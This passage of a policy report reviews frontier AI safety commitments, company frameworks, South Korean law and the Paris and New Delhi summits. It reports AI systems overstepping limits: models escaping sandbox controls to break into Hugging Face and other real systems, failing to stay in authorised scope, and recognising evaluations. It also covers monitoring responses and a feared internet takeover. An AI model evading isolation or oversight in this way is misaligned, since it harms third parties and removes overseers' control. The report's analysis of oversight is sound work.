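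SaferAI's method gives companies credit for making a promise, whatever its quality. Alder would get about the same mark for a threshold of five networks as for three. A careful company scores badly if it writes little down, and breaking a promise doesn't lower a company's score. xAI, for example, had committed to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its tests.

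The xAI case also shows why the Seoul rule on explaining changes matters. xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August 2025, omitted the thresholds. SaferAI found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a retreat from a reasonable correction. The Future of Life Institute reported that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally.

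The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and notes that most risk management is still voluntary. It also warns that models have become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them, so dangerous capabilities may go undetected. A company could then follow its framework exactly and never learn that a model had crossed a threshold. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* notes that developers often control key information, so outsiders may not notice either. On whether companies follow their frameworks, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) summarises the experts' view as "implementation can be mixed".

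### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, while claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On 2 April, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google executive Tulsee Doshi said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow with the production version. TIME reported that Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

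Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The company mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

Sixty UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments in an open letter of 29 August, which the campaign group published as PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025). The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne. They asked Google to:

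- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, with dates

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* bases its accusation on two commitments: to assess risks before deployment, considering external evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how outsiders are involved.

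Google answered that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". It said that its models undergo rigorous checks during development, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone them too. It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 only after the release on 25 March.

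Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations but set no date for doing so, which weakens the complaint about the late report. A rule requiring publication on release day might also lead evaluators to rush. Still, the public had the model for a month before it could read the detailed results.

Google could point to its internal evaluations as testing before deployment, though outsiders had no way to check them. Giving AISI late access undermined one of the main purposes of a government testing body, finding problems before the public can use a model. But Google could argue that, given the words "as appropriate", it had broken no promise. The problem predated the Seoul summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites an April 2024 report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to pre-release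 testing had yet to provide it.

The parliamentarians' strongest complaint was about the role of outsiders. Google had promised to explain that role, but its model card was vague about it, and the company did not answer when journalists asked whether the UK or US institute had tested the model. However, the commitments do not require a separate explanation for every model. They also do not define deployment, so Google could call a model "experimental" while offering it to the general public.

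Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. The letter brought Google some bad publicity and may have prompted it to name its testers. Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI, for example, published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said the group had focused on Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and called for "real regulation" in place of voluntary commitments.

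### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, the summit's co-host, has made some of these safety measures a legal duty. Its AI Basic Act and Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) calls South Korea the first country to establish formal safety requirements for frontier AI, though the EU, a bloc of countries, has older duties for such models.

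The decree applies these requirements to "high-performance AI", which Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes as systems trained using at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Companies responsible for these systems may have to implement a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life cycle, and report on what they have done. Foreign companies that offer AI in South Korea need to check whether the law covers them before launch.

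Unlike the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, this one depends on the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins. A developer also cannot avoid the duties by choosing an easier test. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger, since a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes draft rules that also covered systems "otherwise designated" as frontier or high-risk. Under those drafts, ministerial notices would specify what companies must document and when they must file it, and non-binding guidelines would cover the details.

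The law regulates "high-impact" AI separately, based on how it is used. CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment among these uses. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system can fall under both sets of rules.

The penalties are small. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The fine applies to companies that fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobey a minister's order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglected its risk management plan would therefore probably be fined only if it ignored such an order.

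Civil society groups called regulation under the draft decree "virtually non-existent", while companies said it would "hinder AI competitiveness", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). None of the duties Cooley lists requires a developer to withhold a model whose risks it cannot reduce. Naver and Samsung, the two South Korean signatories, therefore promised more in 2024 than those duties would require.

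## How Anthropic and OpenAI changed their promises

In Seoul, Anthropic and OpenAI promised that in extreme cases they would stop work on a model whose risks they could not reduce. Anthropic had already published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI had followed within months with its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have since made some of their promises depend on what competitors do. In 2026 both also slowed their own work, although doing so had some downsides for them. The new wording of their frameworks only partly explains why they slowed down.

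### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The early Responsible Scaling Policy worked much like Alder's framework. At each threshold, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

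The pledge had practical effects, by Anthropic's account. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the standard so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The previous version had excluded only the most sophisticated of these insiders. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model hardly affected the risk. This may be correct, but outsiders have reason to be suspicious because Anthropic relaxed the requirement in the month it took effect.

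Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For more dangerous models, it sets out the arguments for safety that every developer should be able to make, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

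The promise to delay survives in an appendix. It applies to a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into a single year. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
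- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers what seems to be the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic may go ahead. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

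In return, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance, must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. About once a year an outside firm will audit Anthropic's compliance with the main procedures. Anthropic must also commission an adequacy review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that safety researchers would need. A separate roadmap lists safety goals, which the company describes as public targets and "not hard commitments".

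By 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months. That version still included an appendix on competitors.

### The case for the change, and against it

When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

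Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. A single company may be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic once had in mind. The research institute RAND judged the highest standard of protection for model weights "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

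Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world could end up less safe.

Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before it faced that choice. The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Every developer that is behind or level with its competitors can make the same argument about competition, so if all of them accept it, nobody pauses. The difficulties with tests and with RAND's standard are good reasons to rewrite thresholds and safeguards, but only the argument about competition supports making a pause depend on Anthropic's position in the race.

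Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this, or why it would then stop. Under the old policy, outsiders could at least point to a threshold and ask whether a model had crossed it, but a chief executive's beliefs give them no such threshold.

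### OpenAI's clause on competitors

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

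OpenAI can lower its standards only if a competitor has done something dangerous; a close race is not enough. It must also tell the public about the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The last condition offers little protection if the competitor is truly reckless, because almost anything OpenAI did would be stricter than what a company with no safeguards does.

A company can also avoid a burdensome requirement by interpreting it narrowly. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity, and safety experts said the company had failed to apply the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that these safeguards applied only when a model could also operate independently for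 long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The framework gave nobody outside the company the authority to settle the dispute.

That reading became harder to defend in July. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models had reportedly operated independently for days.

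On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Under the new, stricter measures, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

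OpenAI tightened its rules in the same year that Anthropic weakened its pledge. But OpenAI published many of the new rules as guidelines and blog posts, and in late September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices. There were also doubts about who would apply the rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denies this (The Next Web, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). State laws now impose some duties on companies that change their frameworks, but they still don't need outside consent to make the changes.

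### When a company can afford to pause alone

A small example shows why companies worry about pausing alone. Suppose Alder has one competitor, Birch, and each must decide whether to pause for better safeguards or go ahead. The market is worth 10 points. If both companies make the same choice, they split it evenly, but a company that goes ahead alone takes 8 points and leaves the other 2. Each company also loses 2 points on average for every model that goes ahead without the safeguards, because an accident would damage the whole industry.

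| | Birch pauses | Birch goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder pauses** | Alder 5, Birch 5 | Alder 0, Birch 6 |
| **Alder goes ahead** | Alder 6, Birch 0 | Alder 1, Birch 1 |

If Birch pauses, Alder gets 6 points by going ahead and 5 by pausing. If Birch goes ahead, Alder gets 1 point by going ahead and nothing by pausing. Either way, Alder does better by going ahead, and the same is true for Birch. They end up with 1 point each, although they would have had 5 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

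In the summer of 2026, employees of AI companies described the same problem in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted. They warned of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and said that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier.

Whatever Birch does, going ahead gains Alder 3 points of the market and loses it 2 points in accident risk, so Alder will keep a promise to pause if its losses from going ahead rise above 3 points. A fine of 2 points would raise them enough, as would customers and staff leaving in protest, or an incident that convinced Alder that its own model was twice as dangerous as it had thought. A short pause is easier to keep than a long one because it gives up less of the market.

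Companies that face the same choice with every new model may cooperate without a law. Alder gains 1 extra point by going ahead now, but if Birch retaliates in the next round, Alder gets 1 point in that round instead of 5. This threat is enough to deter Alder if Alder values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. But Birch must be able to see whether Alder paused, and the threat fails if a single round decides the race, which could happen if the winner's model can rapidly build better successors.

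Anthropic's claim that pausing alone could make the world less safe goes further than this example supports. If Alder pauses alone, each company's expected loss from accidents falls from 4 points to 2. The claim holds only if Alder's absence makes Birch's model more than twice as dangerous, perhaps because nobody develops the safeguards that Birch would have copied. Anthropic can point out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks soon after its own, which shows that companies do copy each other, at least in their written policies. It is less clear whether a company has to be in the lead to have this influence. In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company that is behind can still have some influence by setting an example, though less than a leader would.

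### What slowed the companies down in 2026

The table gives the most likely main cause of each act of restraint.

| Act of restraint | Main cause |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, announced in August | The July incident and the Preparedness Framework |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and paused training environments, announced in August | Incidents |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause in September | An incident |
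| OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests |
| Both companies' pledge to admit outside evaluators | The July incident, then pressure from a competitor |
| Anthropic's delay of its next model, announced in November | Its own decision |

OpenAI's August pause is the best evidence that a framework can restrain a company. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release while it secured its research systems, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's new urgency to the July incident and to early evidence that a model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at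 that level until it had worked out further safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level.

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The incident probably mattered more than this suggests, given that the company listed it first in its own explanation. The two causes probably reinforced each other. The framework set out what OpenAI should do about Astra, and the incident made it harder to argue for a lenient reading of the framework.

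Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the work brought significant costs and delays to frontier research, and estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing needed to run it. In terms of the example, OpenAI had just learned that the accident risk was higher than it had assumed, and it gave up only two weeks.

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found that its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The incidents, rather than a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, appear to have prompted these measures.

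OpenAI paused a second time after a model in training got limited access to the internet on 20 September despite the controls. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The failure came only a month after OpenAI had announced its tighter security. In October, the company's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences.

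GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because OpenAI held back a finished product. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It does not attribute the decision to a particular threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the framework required OpenAI to hold the model back or managers thought it was not ready.

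Outside pressure is the hardest cause to trace. Fortune noticed that OpenAI's phrase "pacing model development" echoed the employees' letter. This suggests that the letter influenced how OpenAI described its decision, but does not show that it influenced the decision itself.

### The pledge to admit outside evaluators

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July incident had shown how a group of AI agents could pursue goals nobody had set. He feared that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought current models would make an extra year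 or two very useful.

Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that those countries' governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first. The evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The second proposal is legally harder because competitors that agree to slow down may violate antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk.

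Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that independent evaluators were "a great idea" and added, "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not back any specific policy.

OpenAI's quick response supports Anthropic's view that companies copy each other's good practices. The promise was also fairly easy to make, because letting an evaluator in does not require a company to delay anything. It is useful because outside evaluators can show whether a company is keeping its other promises. Birch can respond to what Alder does only if somebody reliable reports it.

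Both companies have started to carry out the pledge. By November, Anthropic was working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot has protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment but thought the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

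### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model. The company delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to give itself time to improve the model's security and alignment. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued, which partly offsets the delay. The company will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient by January.

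The appendix on competitors probably did not require any of this. Amodei said that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is why he called six weeks "very substantial". With gaps that small, Anthropic would struggle to claim a significant lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the announcement, notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic therefore paused alone, in roughly the situation where its new policy allows it to continue.

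The delay may have cost Anthropic less than the example suggests. The company had floated on the stock market on 19 November, and Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that its shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, and the essay announcing the delay also contained other news about the business. Still, investors did not obviously punish the company for slowing down. A delay of six months, or one that let a competitor take the lead, would be a harder test.

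Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable, though safety research may continue. This gives people time to study the model before it helps to build its successor. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait about 60 to 90 days, with regulators able to extend the period. Anthropic is therefore willing to wait longer if its competitors must do the same.

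## The summits in Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

A company that will slow down only if its competitors do the same needs a standard that applies to all of them. In Seoul, ministers had planned to work on one part of such a standard, shared thresholds for severe risks, before the next summit. France hosted that summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The companies' safety frameworks were also due by then. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed to define red lines for AI in Paris. A little over half of the companies published a framework on time, and the governments defined no thresholds.

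### The wider agenda in Paris

The French organisers chose five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. The severe risks that had dominated the programme at Bletchley Park now came mainly under trust. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, described a significant shift from an exclusive focus on safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI.

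About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the Paris summit's final statement. They pledged to work towards AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", and that respects human rights and benefits the labour market, according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*. They also wanted to prevent a few companies from dominating the market. The summit created an observatory for AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition for sustainable AI that hoped to attract leading companies.

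On safety, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. They did not assess the new frameworks, ask anyone else to do so, or set another date for the thresholds. The statement included no consequences for companies that had missed their deadline.

There is a reasonable case for the wider agenda, because a summit about thresholds gives leaders little to decide if their countries have no frontier developer to supervise. Most countries have none, but all have workers whose jobs may change, and many worry about depending on foreign technology. The wider agenda also attracted more governments. Twenty-eight countries signed at Bletchley Park, about twice as many in Paris, and nearly ninety in New Delhi a year later. President Emmanuel Macron also had a national interest. TVC News describes his message as very pro-business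 and notes that governments were eager to gain an advantage in building AI.

Critics thought this breadth had reduced the attention given to safety. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement dated 30 January and reported that it barely mentioned AI's risks. Experts called it a "wasted opportunity". After the summit, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a missed opportunity, although a weak statement suited companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

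The case for a wider agenda explains why France added subjects, but a summit with five themes could still have included a session on thresholds. The difficulty of the work, which UK officials had admitted before Bletchley, is a better excuse, but the ministers in Seoul had promised only to develop proposals. They could have published an unfinished draft or explained the delay.

### Two refusals

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. Their objections were almost opposite.

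US Vice President JD Vance told the summit, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity." According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, he argued that excessive regulation could discourage investment and make it harder for Europe to compete with the US and China, without making people safer. The UK government said the summit's statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

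The British objection is easier to connect with the plans made in Seoul. Shared thresholds for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks would have been a practical way to address national security. But the UK, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, offered no thresholds of its own when it declined to sign the Paris statement.

Binding rules did not fill the gap either. Shortly after the summit, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue companies for harm caused by AI. Industry leaders and politicians, including Vance, had criticised the proposal.

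### The New Delhi commitments

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, observes that the series had begun with existential risks but now centred on the real-world impact of AI. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) describes the new focus as diffusion, adoption and development.

Companies still made promises, which India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 19 February as the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the participants. All seven had signed in Seoul. Four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, also took part, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

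Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that in the first commitment, companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, which should help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Indian ministry's description, given in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is looser. It says participants will work together to "generate evidence that supports policymaking", which a company could perhaps do without publishing much.

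Governments need this information. Participants in Michelle Donelan's session at Bletchley Park had already called for data on use, and only the developer or the company running the service can see how millions of people use a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published studies of this kind in 2025, so for them the promise mostly meant continuing that work. But aggregated data is little help in assessing severe risks. If Alder reported that 4% of conversations with Alder-4 were about network security, an economist might learn something about the demand for programmers, but the figure would not show whether one of those users was planning to break into a water utility.

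Under the second commitment, companies are to strengthen how they test models in different languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this a clear but nonbinding requirement, the first of its kind, and credits it to years of research and advocacy by specialists in language technology.

This commitment has some value for safety. Suppose Alder has trained its model to refuse requests for help with intrusions but has checked the refusals only in English. A criminal might get that help by asking in Bengali, and tests in more languages could reveal the gap before release. However, a company could also keep its promise by testing whether the model answers school questions well in Bengali. Those tests would be useful to Indian pupils but would not help protect the water utility.

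The table compares the main duties in the Seoul text with the two New Delhi commitments.

| Duty in the Seoul commitments | Nearest counterpart in New Delhi |
|---|---|
| Assess severe risks before deployment | Evaluations in more languages and settings, which need not cover severe risks |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | None |
| Apply safeguards and protect unreleased weights | None |
| Stop development or deployment in extreme cases | None |
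| Assign responsibility and resources inside the company | None |
| Report on implementation and explain the role of outsiders | Findings on how people use AI |

Time also noted that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate government action on AI risks. Companies that had signed in Seoul did not withdraw those promises by signing new ones. But the New Delhi text did not commit the four Indian developers, which had not signed in Seoul, to look for severe risks.

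Outsiders can check the new promises more easily than the old ones. They can see whether a company has published findings on use, whereas almost any behaviour can fit a promise to test "as appropriate". However, the easily checked promises cover less dangerous matters.

On 24 February, five days after Vaishnaw's announcement, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with the conditional version. Anthropic explained the change in public, as the Seoul text required, but governments had given up their one regular occasion to question such a change together.

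### What governments agreed to in New Delhi

ThePrint (2026) reported that 88 countries had endorsed the governments' own text, the New Delhi Declaration, by the end of the summit. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 countries and international organisations. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration.

CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* says the declaration contains voluntary principles for AI development, access, trust and international cooperation, grouped under seven pillars called "chakras". Governments emphasised that everyone should share in the benefits of AI and that countries should cooperate while respecting national sovereignty.

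Much of the practical work consists of sharing knowledge and guidance. Under the plans The Asia Group lists, a Global AI Impact Commons will collect successful uses of AI so that other countries can copy them. A network will connect scientific institutions, and another platform will spread knowledge about uses in fields such as education, health and farming. Governments also received voluntary principles for teaching AI skills, a playbook for preparing workers, and guidance on energy-efficient infrastructure.

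The part closest to company safety measures is the Trusted AI Commons, which will pool technical tools, benchmarks and best practices for secure and reliable AI. It could save a small developer from having to design its own tests. But it does not set a shared threshold, so a developer may ignore these resources, or use them, get a worrying result and release the model anyway.

According to Time, the White House official Michael Kratsios said during the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The US still endorsed the declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris. This suggests that American officials did not expect the new declaration to constrain them or their companies.

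### Reporting under the Hiroshima code

The most developed international channel for companies to report on their safety measures comes from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which led to a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including assessing risks before and after release, publishing a model's capabilities and limitations, and investing in security. Like the New Delhi commitments, it is voluntary and sets no common threshold for severe risk.

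The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, to find ways of monitoring whether organisations apply the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire in mid-2024 and launched it at the Paris summit, according to its *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The questionnaire provided a way to describe company safety measures but imposed no new duty.

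CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* lists seven subjects in the questionnaire:

- how the organisation identifies risks
- information security
- transparency
- governance
- ways of authenticating AI-generated content
- research on AI safety
- work that advances human and global interests

Alder could answer the first question by describing its replica networks, its threshold of three successful intrusions and the specialists it hired to attack its safeguards. The OECD would publish the answers in full under Alder's name, next to those of its competitors. Readers could compare the companies without searching through frameworks that use different terms. They could also see whether Alder changed its account the following year, because the OECD encourages annual updates.

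Thirteen companies had promised to take part when the OECD launched the scheme, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). Five of them had signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven of the others were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, which reflects the start of the Hiroshima process under Japan's G7 presidency. Meta, xAI and Mistral were not on the list.

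The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, according to its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Its later accounts put the first round at 20 organisations and then at 25 reports, presumably because some arrived late. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* uses the higher figure. Even 25 overstates the participation of frontier AI developers, since the participants include telecommunications companies, advisory firms and universities.

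The OECD now accepts reports at any time from developers, companies that offer AI services, and organisations that use AI. It planned to include reports it received by 1 September 2026 in its next review.

A listing on the OECD's website is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD also warns that taking part does not show compliance with any other framework. The scheme provides neither a compliance audit nor an adequacy review, as the first section defines them. If Alder wrote that it tests every model before release, a reader would have only Alder's word for it. The published answer might still be useful later if a journalist or former employee showed that it was false, because a false public statement would embarrass Alder more than silence would.

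The OECD analysed the first round in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to the summary in EACCNY's *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, the analysis found that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure. Many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including red-teaming and AI-based tools.

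These findings deserve some caution because the organisations volunteered and described their own work, and those with little to describe had good reason not to take part. The first round of reports is also weak evidence of growth, because there is no earlier round to compare it with. The second review should be more informative, particularly if it shows which companies dropped a practice they had reported in 2025.

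### From the UN dialogue to the Paris Call

The United Nations held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, said there that AI governance must put people at the centre. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that he wants companies, researchers and civil society to have a real part in it alongside governments. Unlike the G7, the dialogue gives countries without frontier developers a place to discuss AI governance. But because it includes every UN member, it is a slow way to agree on a test for the next model.

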